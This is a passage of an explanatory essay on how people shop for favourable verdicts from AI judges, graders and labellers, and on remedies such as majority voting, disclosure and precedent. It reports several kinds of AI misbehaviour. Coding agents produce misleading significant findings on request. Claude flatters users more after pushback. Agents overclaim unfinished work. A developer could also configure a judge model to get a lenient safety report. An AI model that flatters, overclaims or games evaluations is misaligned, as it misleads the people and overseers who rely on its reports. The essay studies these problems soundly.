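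Liao and colleagues point out that they could equally have trained the model in the other direction, so that the separate verdicts matched the verdict on the whole set. If the separate verdicts were too strict, the trained model is now more consistently strict. Repeated readings leave the same problem in an essay grader.

Clearer rules also helped. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* had earlier shown how vague such rules can be. In that study, judge models checked real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of those rules, the judges disagreed with one another in more than half of the conversations.

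Liao and colleagues automated the rewriting. One AI system revised the rules to make them less ambiguous while another searched for conversations that the revised rules still failed to settle. The researchers kept the two best versions, both of which added rules about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. With the same Gemma model as judge, these versions removed the mismatch in 18 and 21 percent of conversations and created a new mismatch in 4 percent.

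Written priorities don't help every judge, though. The original Model Spec ranks its rules on five levels, but the main test left those ranks out. Restoring them reduced mismatches for three of the six models, including Gemma, but increased mismatches for two and made no clear difference for the other. Gemma also rewrote the rules in the automated method, so the revised rules may suit it better than they would suit Claude Haiku 5.5.

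### Training models on written principles

Some developers train models to follow written principles by having a judge model check sample replies and rewarding those that pass. According to Liao and colleagues, these systems typically check a reply against individual rules and then combine the results. If the developer later tests the model by showing a judge the whole document of principles, the test will probably be more lenient than the training was, so it could report fewer violations even if the model's behaviour had not improved.

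If a developer shows the judge the whole document during training, the judge may reward replies that break a rule meant to be absolute. Checking one rule at a time avoids this but may penalise good replies for lacking warmth or creativity. On their project page, Liao and colleagues suggest that inconsistent judging could leave models with an incoherent understanding of the rules and make their behaviour unreliable. They have not yet trained a model with a more consistent judge to see whether its behaviour improves.

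An AI judge can give the same verdict every time it is shown one rule, and the opposite verdict every time it is shown 57. A company that wanted a favourable safety report could therefore show the judge every rule at once, without having to repeat the query. Outsiders reading such a report should ask how many rules the judge saw at a time.

Checking 57 rules separately takes 57 requests for every reply, so a reasonable compromise would be to check the absolute rules one at a time and the style rules together. The developer would still have to write down which rule takes priority when two conflict, because otherwise the judge model's choice between them could vary each time.

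## Choosing among model labels in research

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example to mark each of 10,000 online replies as hostile or civil. They then combine the labels to test a hypothesis, such as whether women politicians receive more hostile replies than men. A researcher who wants a particular result can try several models and prompts (the instructions a model receives) and publish only the combination that produces it. Readers of the paper then see only the chosen result, like a court or an employer who is shown one chosen answer.

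P-hacking is the old problem of trying different analyses of the same data until one gives a statistically significant result. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one in the data if no real difference exists. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the labels vary instead of the analysis.

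### How often an ordinary choice misled

Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from published datasets, such as identifying the stance of tweets and the economic ideology of sentences in British party manifestos. Eighteen models labelled the texts at temperature zero, with five to seven prompts per task. Most prompts came from earlier studies or their labelling guidelines, and the rest were paraphrases.

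The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses that each compared two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. They ran the same statistical test on human labels and on model labels. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a difference that the human labels did not, did not show one that the human labels did, or showed it in the opposite direction. The team dropped texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so every remaining text had an agreed human label, unlike the split appeals.

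| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The first column covers hypotheses where the human labels show no difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where they do. The overall figure weights both kinds equally, so for GPT-4o it is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) ÷ 2, or about 31%. A researcher who chose GPT-4o and a sensible prompt in good faith would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion almost one time in three.

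Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusions differ even though the evidence is nearly the same. Error rates came close to 70 percent near the significance cut-off, but they were also high well away from it.

GPT-4o produced false differences three times as often as random labels did. Unlike random mistakes, a model's mistakes may affect one group more than the other. Suppose 30 percent of the texts in each group are hostile, and the model's only mistake is to mark another 2 in every 100 texts from one group as hostile, perhaps because that group uses more slang. Its labels are 99 percent accurate overall. With 500 texts in each group, the gap between 30 and 32 percent has a p-value of about 0.5 and looks like chance. With 10,000 in each group, the p-value is about 0.002, so labelling more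 texts makes the false difference look more convincing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a similar warning about models that are 95 percent accurate.

### Producing a result on purpose

Baumann and colleagues also found that, for 94.4 percent of hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases and reversed it in 68.3 percent.

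The paper's summary exaggerates with its claim that a few paraphrases are enough to present "virtually anything" as significant. These figures come from at least 90 combinations per task, including some very small models that a reviewer might question. Even with only the seven strongest models, though, a dishonest researcher could still find a false difference for 69.7 percent of hypotheses and hide a real one in 68.1 percent.

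They are lower than the average error rate would suggest, though. The seven models found a false difference about 27 percent of the time, but about 30 percent of hypotheses never yielded one in at least 35 tries. As with resampling, the chance varies between questions, and the average doesn't show how much.

### One result from five prompts

Even defensible prompts can produce very different results from the same texts. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model labelled texts by their stance on abortion. The correct share opposed to abortion was 67.5 percent, but the model's labels put it at 37.1 percent with a prompt that stressed safety and 53.9 percent with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

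A researcher could use such differences. Suppose that 30 percent of 1,000 replies to women politicians are hostile, compared with 28 percent of 1,000 replies to men. The researcher tries five reasonable prompts.

| Prompt | Hostile, to women | Hostile, to men | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 31% | 29% | 2 points | 0.33 |
| With a definition of hostility | 24% | 23% | 1 point | 0.60 |
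| With labelled examples | 35% | 32% | 3 points | 0.16 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 38% | 33% | 5 points | 0.02 |
| Choice of "hostile" or "civil" | 27% | 27% | 0 points | 1.00 |

The published paper reports only the step-by-step prompt and a significant gap of 5 points, two and a half times the true gap. Readers can examine the prompt and find nothing wrong with it, and they can rerun it on the same model and get much the same labels. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a result chosen this way can look reproducible.

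A sceptical reader might discount the result by multiplying the p-value by the number of attempts, which is a simple, cautious correction. The p-value stays at 0.02 for one attempt but rises to 0.10 for five and 0.40 for twenty. The reader doesn't know how many attempts were made. An honest researcher who tried only the step-by-step prompt would have published exactly the same paper, so assuming twenty attempts would be unfair to that researcher.

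If the researcher discloses all five attempts, the reader can see that only one was significant and that the gaps average 2.2 points. The sensible conclusion is that any difference is probably small and that 2,000 replies are too few to establish it. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies this approach to published research. It reports results for many combinations of choices and finds that switching models can change the estimates.

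Only a comparison with careful human labels could show which prompt labels the replies correctly, so disclosure alone isn't enough. The step-by-step prompt might be the best of the five at recognising veiled insults. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) recommends taking the majority label from several equivalent prompts, which makes the result depend less on any one wording. But a majority can't correct a mistake the prompts share, such as the Mistral model's underestimates. A researcher can also choose which attempts to disclose, and disclosing four near-copies of the successful prompt would make a weak result look reliable.

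### Which corrections helped

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to reduce errors. The simplest was to run the test on the human labels alone. With 100 human labels, false differences fell to about 10 percent. With 1,000, the overall error was about 20 percent, lower than with any method that used a model.

This comparison favours people, because the human labels were also the standard for a correct conclusion. A random sample of them was therefore unbiased, though it could be too small. In a real study, human labellers make mistakes too, so their advantage would be smaller.

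Adding the human labels to the model's labels without adjustment left the rate of false differences at 30 to 38 percent. Other methods use the human sample to estimate the model's errors and adjust the result. One of them, confidence-driven inference, brought the rate down to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels. But such corrections also missed more real differences than the unadjusted mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. Choosing the model that best matched the human sample reduced the overall error by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

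### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

In an ordinary study, researchers can prevent p-hacking by preregistering, or publishing their plan before they collect the data. Preregistration offers little protection when the texts and the model are already available, because researchers can try every prompt first and then preregister the one that gave the result they wanted. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that researchers commit to a prompt and settings before running them on the next suitable model to be released. In their sample, the median wait for such a model was about ten days.

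They tested this on 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, using two questions with no real effect to find. In one, the models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written. All were presumably human, so the team counted a setting as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3 percent as AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none as AI when it saw one review at a time with a plain prompt, but 11 to 13 percent when it saw ten at once. In the other, the models judged from food diaries which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, and a hack meant choosing it in at least 53 percent of cases.

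Of the 23 hacks on the reviews, 17 (74 percent) failed on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 (73 percent) on the diaries. Many of the diary hacks were probably luck, because a fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31 percent of the time. Across all models, 44 of the 184 usable diary results (24 percent) counted as hacks. Settings that had just worked did so again on the next model 27 percent of the time, so past success barely improved the odds. Only two of the 184 results reached 59 percent, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance.

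Committing to a setting in advance still removes most of the gain from searching. Of the 18 models with usable diary results, 15 had at least one successful setting among the 11 or fewer that ran. A researcher free to search would therefore usually have found one, while a researcher who had to commit in advance would have succeeded about a quarter of the time. Newer models may also be harder to exploit on some questions. None of the five released from April 2026 onwards reached 3 percent on the reviews with any setting.

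### Agents that search on request

Researchers can now have AI agents search for a favourable result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave AI coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test fixed in advance would be significant 5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 percent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88 percent, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98 percent. Because the agents were asked to look for a finding, these rates don't apply to an agent given a fixed plan. The agents were choosing among analyses rather than labels, but both kinds of selection can mislead readers in the same way.

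To correct the p-value, Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent, rerun it on many subsets of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then calculate how often it does so on the subsets where that analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a multiplier for the p-value. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the results, the multiplier is 1. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna tried to restrain its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. A multiplier of that size would raise a p-value of 0.02 to about 0.05.

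In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5 percent. However, it covers only the agent's choices, not those of a person who reads the first result, rewrites the request and starts the agent again, because a person's choices can't be rerun.

Researchers can keep selecting favourable AI verdicts when their paper goes out for review. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers' scores can change without any change to a paper's scientific substance.

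### Do ordinary users ask until they are satisfied?

These experiments show what a determined person or an instructed agent can do. There is very little evidence on whether ordinary chatbot users do the same. No published study seems to have measured how often people take the same contested question to a new session, or whether they stop once they like the verdict.

People ask a model again for many reasons, so a repeated request doesn't necessarily mean that they want a more favourable verdict. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, at least 277 respondents had used the option to regenerate an answer. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that 44.4 percent of chat users of a design assistant reformulated their requests, mostly to adjust what it had made, as in "make it bluer". *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) treats repeated prompts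 as a sign that the user is struggling. One user in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) asked for phone-wallpaper ideas a second time and added only the word "Best".

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which analysed about 38,000 conversations. Users pushed back against Claude's answer in 21 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 percent on other subjects. Claude was flattering in 18 percent of the conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without, so arguing may sometimes get users a more favourable answer. But these users were arguing within one session, and some may have been correcting a real mistake. The sample also kept only one conversation per user, so it could not show anyone taking the same dispute to a new chat.

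Public requests are easier to study. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 posts from 2025 in which people on the social network X called on its chatbot, Grok. Some asked "Who is right?" during an argument. In the sample, 76.8 percent of users called on Grok only once, which suggests that most were not asking repeatedly in public. However, a random sample misses many repeat requests, and it can't show what people asked other chatbots in private.

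Many people could easily compare chatbots. Half of U.S. adults had used one by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). The shares for individual products in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) add up to 116 percent of adults, so the average user has tried about two, though not necessarily with the same question.

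One experiment suggests that people don't always want agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 participants chose which of three AI advisers to ask about a dilemma. The most popular adviser, with 40 percent, shared their values but favoured a different decision. The other two both supported the participant's decision and got 31 and 29 percent. People may be less open-minded when the dispute is their own, or when they need a verdict to show someone else.

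AI companies could measure this behaviour from their own records. They could find users who asked the same contested question in several sessions, and check whether those users were more likely to stop after a favourable verdict than an unfavourable one. People who were only checking the answer should be about as likely to stop after either.

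## Remedies and what they cost

A person shopping for a favourable verdict can ask again, reword the question or switch models. Most remedies block only some of these routes.

| Remedy | Asking again | Rewording | Switching models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decoding | Blocked, with the right software | Open | Open | Everyone gets one arbitrary answer |
| Majority vote | Harder, unless the question is close | Open | Harder if everyone must use the same mixed panel | Many runs per verdict |
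| Reporting the split | Little to gain | Partly open | Partly open | No clear answer |
| Binding the first answer | Blocked | Blocked if the system recognises the question | Blocked if companies share records | Lost privacy, lasting mistakes |
| Written rules and past rulings | Harder | Harder | Harder if models share the rulings | Upkeep, and a first ruling that affects everyone |
| Disclosing every run | Visible | Visible | Visible | Effort, and no proof that the record is complete |
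| Classifier | Blocked | Depends on its training | Open | Mistakes repeat for everyone |

### Fixed decoding

The most direct remedy is to remove chance from the model's choice of words, but setting the temperature to zero does not do this on its own, as the Colorado case showed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two chatbots' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed. It gave more than one verdict on ten of the 50 prompts, and on those ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time, roughly what an 8–2 split would produce. The same chatbot won overall in all ten rounds, so the inconsistency did not change the ranking, but someone with a single case could still get a different verdict on another run.

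A company can get exact repeats by also fixing the order in which its servers add numbers, as Horace He and colleagues did, though this slows the model somewhat. It would have to keep old versions of the model running too. Asking the same question again would then be pointless, because every try would return the same text.

Greedy decoding makes a model repeat the same verdict, but that verdict may not be the one the model reaches most often under random sampling. Suppose a model can open its answer in three ways, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent. The first opening leads to a verdict for the tenant, and the other two lead to a verdict for the landlord. With random sampling, the landlord wins 60 percent of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely opening, so the tenant wins every time.

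Under fixed decoding, users can still shop for a favourable verdict by rewording the prompt, because each wording has its own fixed verdict. GPT-4 changed sides in the insurance study even without random sampling. Fixed decoding is more useful for checking a verdict than for preventing this, since an opponent can run the same prompt and see whether the answer is the same.

### Majority voting

A service could instead run the question several times in separate sessions and return only the most common verdict. With 11 runs, the favourable verdict needs at least six votes. If its chance on each run is p, the chance that the panel returns it is

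the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 11. If p is 30 percent, the result is 7.8 percent. The table compares a person who can get five single answers with one who can get five panel verdicts.

| Chance on each run | One panel of 11 | At least once in five single answers | At least once in five panels |
|---|---|---|---|
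| 10% | 0.03% | 41% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 83% | 33% |
| 40% | 25% | 92% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 97% |

Majority voting strengthens whatever lean the model has. If a single run has a 40 percent chance of giving the favourable verdict, a majority vote needs about 65 runs to cut that chance to 5 percent. At 45 percent it needs about 270, and at 50 percent no number of runs helps. Voting therefore gives the least protection on evenly split questions, where shopping is easiest.

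The service also has to keep users from picking out individual runs. If a verdict comes up in 30 percent of runs, someone who runs the 11 sessions personally has a 98 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and can keep that result.

Voting can also improve accuracy. For two of the three models that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested on summaries, the majority of three runs was more accurate than the best single run. The gain is smaller when the criteria are clear. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether an AI agent that had left a review unfinished admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed to have covered everything. All eight runs agreed in 91 percent of the 774 cases, and a single verdict matched the majority about 98 percent of the time, so paying for eight runs would change few verdicts.

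A majority verdict may change when the instructions are reworded. When Yagubyan gave the judge models a second, equivalent set of instructions, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases, although the test covered only ten questions.

A panel of different models makes switching models harder if everyone has to use the same panel. It can also even out differences in strictness. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three judge models, of which Gemini 3.1 seemed the strictest, and reports that a majority vote reduced the influence of any one model's strictness.

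But different models make many of the same mistakes. If nine judges were each right 70 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 90 percent of the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the real panel did no better, in any meaningful way, than its best single member. A common formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

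Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges count as only about two independent ones, so a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it looks. Giving more accurate judges more weight closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and a panel whose judges err independently.

### Reporting the split, or declining to rule

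A vote of six to five and a vote of eleven to none produce the same verdict. If the service also reports the count, the user and anyone who receives the verdict can see how close the vote was.

A shopper could still ask for a new count. If a model is evenly divided, a panel of 11 runs gives the shopper's side eight or more votes 11 percent of the time, and a shopper who asks for five panels has a 45 percent chance of getting at least one such result. With 100 runs, a split that lopsided would almost never occur, so a service that reports splits should use many runs on close questions, which makes those answers expensive.

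Having the model estimate the split in a single answer would cost less, but *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would work. Jhang asked models for five weighted probability estimates in one answer and took their weighted average. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2 percent when asked directly, and its five estimates averaged 1.925 percent.

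This format did not reliably improve the answers across the tests. In one experiment on problems with a known correct probability, asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. The model writes each estimate after seeing the earlier ones, so the five are not independent. These tests did not involve disputes, but the same objection applies to a "60–40" that a model writes in a single run.

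Judge models may also pick a side when they should report a conflict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested panels of three judges on claims with conflicting evidence. Even when the judges were allowed to answer that the evidence conflicted, the panel wrongly picked a side on 27 claims from one dataset. On 13 of those claims, two judges outvoted one that had declined to pick a side, so reporting the dissent would have warned the reader.

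A model can also give arguments instead of a verdict. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, recommend that judges ask for the strongest argument for one reading of a phrase and then, in a new chat, for the strongest argument against it. In the paper's test with the phrase "physically restrained", Ministral, a small downloadable model, produced plausible arguments on both sides but also invented a dictionary definition. Variation between runs is useful here, because each run may raise a point that the others missed. However, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, warn that answers in a chat window can still anchor a judge's thinking.

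Declining to give a verdict is less helpful to people who need a decision, such as an arbitrator, who cannot settle a dispute with a good argument for each side. A user can keep rewording the question until the model gives a verdict. A model may also present both sides just to avoid taking a position. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

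### Binding the first answer

Courts use preclusion to stop people from suing again over a matter already decided. A chatbot company could do something similar by storing the first verdict each user gets on a question and returning it whenever that user asks again. If the chatbot gives a certain verdict 30 percent of the time, a user's chance of getting it would then stay at 30 percent, however often they asked.

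To enforce this, the company would have to know who was asking, because a user could try again from a second account or a friend's. It would also have to recognise the same dispute in different words and decide when a changed detail made it a new question. To stop users from switching to a rival, companies would have to share their records. This would create a register of people's quarrels, illnesses and legal troubles, linked to their verified identities. Such a register would do far more harm than private shopping, which mostly misleads the shopper.

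The rule would also block people with good reasons to ask again. A tenant may have forgotten to mention a clause in the lease, or the model may have misread a date. Preclusion is fair in court because the losing side has had a hearing and can usually appeal, but a chatbot's first answer is often based on one person's hurried account. If that answer were final, experienced users would rehearse the question elsewhere first, and inexperienced users would have to accept the first answer they got.

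Two people can get most of the benefit by agreeing on the wording, the model and the number of runs before either of them asks, and promising to accept the result. Neither then gains anything by asking again, and no outsider needs a record. Both should approve the account of the facts, since a one-sided account could lead to flattery. Either could still test the question privately beforehand. To prevent this, if they can wait, they could commit to a model that has not been released yet, as Thomas and colleagues proposed for research.

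### Written rules and past rulings

A system of precedent needs no identity checks because it ties each ruling to a question instead of a person. A service could keep an anonymous store of contested questions, with the ruling and reasons for each. When a new question arrived, software would find the most similar earlier rulings, and the model would have to follow them or explain which fact made the new case different. If other models used the same store, users would also gain less by switching between models.

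This treats an answer as a rule for everyone in the same position. In a related passage of Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues describe Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different aims send similar messages. They imagine 1,000 users asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or careful, so Claude can reasonably tell them what not to mix. Claude should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions to make the gas.

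That passage concerns misuse and does not require the same verdict in every session. But the exercise also works for contested questions. If 1,000 people describe the same quarrel to a model that is equally likely to give either verdict, it will tell about 500 that they were right and about 500 that they were wrong. Hardly anyone would choose that policy. Telling all 1,000 what the answer depends on would be more sensible.

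In the constitution, Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They accept that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but argue that rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw. They favour firm rules when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Answer shopping is a form of manipulation, so their reasoning supports firmer rules for verdicts that affect other people.

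A store of rulings needs someone to maintain it and to overrule bad decisions openly. The first ruling on a point would affect everyone who asked later, so it deserves a panel and a human review. Users could still get around a ruling they dislike to some extent by rewording the question, adding details that steer the search away from it. Judge models also tend to apply each rule more leniently when they see many together, so a long list of rules can change the verdicts.

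### Disclosing every run

When other people will rely on a verdict, they can ask to see every attempt behind it. Waldon and colleagues give another example of how much the exact prompt matters. They got a yes from Ministral when they asked Judge Newsom's question about whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the response was that the work was not typically landscaping.

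Waldon, Schneider and the other researchers, most of them at Georgetown University, offer a checklist for anyone who uses a model in legal interpretation:

- Use an open model, so that an opponent or a higher court can question the same version later.
- Record the model, version, date, settings and full conversation, and start from a blank session.
- Try several models and wordings, and report every response.
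- Check the model's factual claims independently.
- Consult experts in language and AI.

The first two steps let other people repeat the test, and the third can expose a fragile verdict. But a lawyer or researcher could still leave out attempts that gave unfavourable answers.

Better software can reduce the work. Nielsen and colleagues recommend ChainForge, a free tool that sends many wordings of a question to several models, repeats each as often as the user likes and saves the results in a timestamped file. They used it to ask GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 the trampoline question ten times each. GPT-4 said yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice, while Gemini leaned towards no all ten times. Newsom had described the answer from Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, as more equivocal, but Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before he published his opinion. Each model was consistent but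 the two disagreed, so repeating the question to only one would have given false confidence.

The same tool would also help a shopper, who could run hundreds of combinations and submit a file of only the favourable results. A timestamp shows when a run happened, but not what else the person tried. An AI company could issue a receipt that counted similar questions from the same account, but this would require some of the tracking that makes it so intrusive to treat the first answer as binding, and it would miss questions asked from other accounts.

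Lawyers may also ignore disclosure rules. Nielsen and colleagues looked at 20 recent filings before California judges who had set rules on AI use, and found no disclosures of it. Perhaps none of the lawyers had used AI, but the researchers suspect that undisclosed use is common. They also cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges reached a decision first and then asked a model to justify it. Publishing the prompt could reveal that order of events, which the model's answer alone would hide.

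Full disclosure also burdens honest users. A lawyer who explores the weaknesses of a case with a chatbot would have to hand that conversation to the other side. A court could limit this by requiring disclosure only when a lawyer cites a model's verdict as evidence.

### Classifiers in place of chatbots

Classifiers, such as the typed decision models in the grading study, choose from a fixed set of answers, so they avoid the long series of word choices behind a chatbot's verdict. One legal example is Arbitrus, a private arbitration system whose developers also wrote the papers promoting it.

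Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, gave Arbitrus a smaller version of Jonathan Choi's rewording test. They report "perfect consistency" across all the wordings.

In an earlier paper, *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (2025), Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren offer to cut the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000 using Arbitrus. Gandall is chief executive of Fortuna Arbitration, the company behind Arbitrus, and McLaren is its chief technology officer. The three ran the system on 100 hypothetical cases and counted no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. According to Letters Blogatory's critical post about the paper, *Against whatever this is* (2025), Arbitrus can question both parties at a hearing and must rule within three days.

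Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, as with AI graders. A program that always ruled for the claimant would pass Choi's test. Rewording can also cause a classifier to make errors, as the emotional rewrites did with the typed decision models.

Classifiers also share mistakes with chatbots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a decision model had made with high confidence. Three language models each repeated 80 or 81 of them. This may be because human raters had disagreed about many of these items, in which case some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers. Even so, replacing the chatbots with the decision model would not have removed most of these errors.

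Gandall and colleagues also describe a system that would give binding answers in advance. A person could ask whether a planned action was legal, and the system would later rule exactly as it had answered. Arbitrus does not offer this, partly because it is unclear whether American arbitration law would allow it. Binding answers would help honest people plan, but they would also let a company submit fifty descriptions of a proposed deal and proceed with the one the system approved.

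### When a consistent model is wrong

If a model always gives the same verdict on the same kind of case, its mistakes affect everyone with that kind of case. Kieffaber et al. respond that a judge's highest aim is "amendable consistency", meaning that a judge should be predictable and people should be able to change the rule. This response has some merit, because one correction can fix a consistent mistake everywhere, while random mistakes keep appearing in different cases.

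People have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, and conflicting rulings help them do so. American appeals courts disagree about whether pointing a gun at someone physically restrains them. Waldon and colleagues list three that hold it does not and five, including Newsom's, that hold it does. Lawyers can see from these decisions that the question is open, and the Supreme Court can settle it. If one model had decided all those cases the same way, lawyers would have seen no sign of a problem in the rulings.

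Askell and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct than one person's. They say this when discussing whether Claude should act on its own if it finds evidence of fraud, but it applies equally to verdicts. They also want Claude to avoid encouraging a "homogenization of views".

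A consistent model also makes loopholes more dependable. A bad argument that a noisy model accepts one time in five is risky to rely on, but one that a consistent model accepts works every time, and the first person to discover it can post the wording online.

An organisation that uses a consistent model should therefore regularly compare a sample of the model's verdicts with careful human decisions. People who lose also need an appeal to someone who does not consult the same model, because it would give the same answer again. The organisation could also have a different model recheck a small share of cases and send any disagreements to a person. This would catch some mistakes, but not those that both models make.

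### Which remedy suits which use

For private advice, such as advice about a quarrel, the model should show how close the question is and what the answer depends on. Users should remain free to ask again without proving their identity, and they will often learn more by telling the story from the other person's side.

An employer or opponent who receives a chatbot's verdict should give it little weight unless it comes with a full record of the attempts. They can also ask a model the question themselves, in words both sides accept. If the verdict is offered as evidence in court, the Georgetown checklist is a sensible minimum, and the opponent should be able to try other wordings on the same model.

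A school that uses an AI grader has more control, because students cannot choose the model or rewrite its instructions. The school can use the same model and instructions for the whole class, compare the grader's marks with a sample of human marks and adjust them if they are too harsh, and accept only one submission per student. Students who think their grade is wrong should be able to ask a person to mark the essay again.

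Binding decisions need several remedies together. The rules and past rulings should be public, the model version should stay fixed during a case, and the parties should receive a complete record of the runs. They should not be able to test drafts on the same judge model before the hearing. Preclusion is much easier to justify here than in private use, because the parties have already identified themselves and had a chance to argue. If the runs split almost evenly, a person should decide the case and give reasons, since a six-to-five split could easily go the other way next time.
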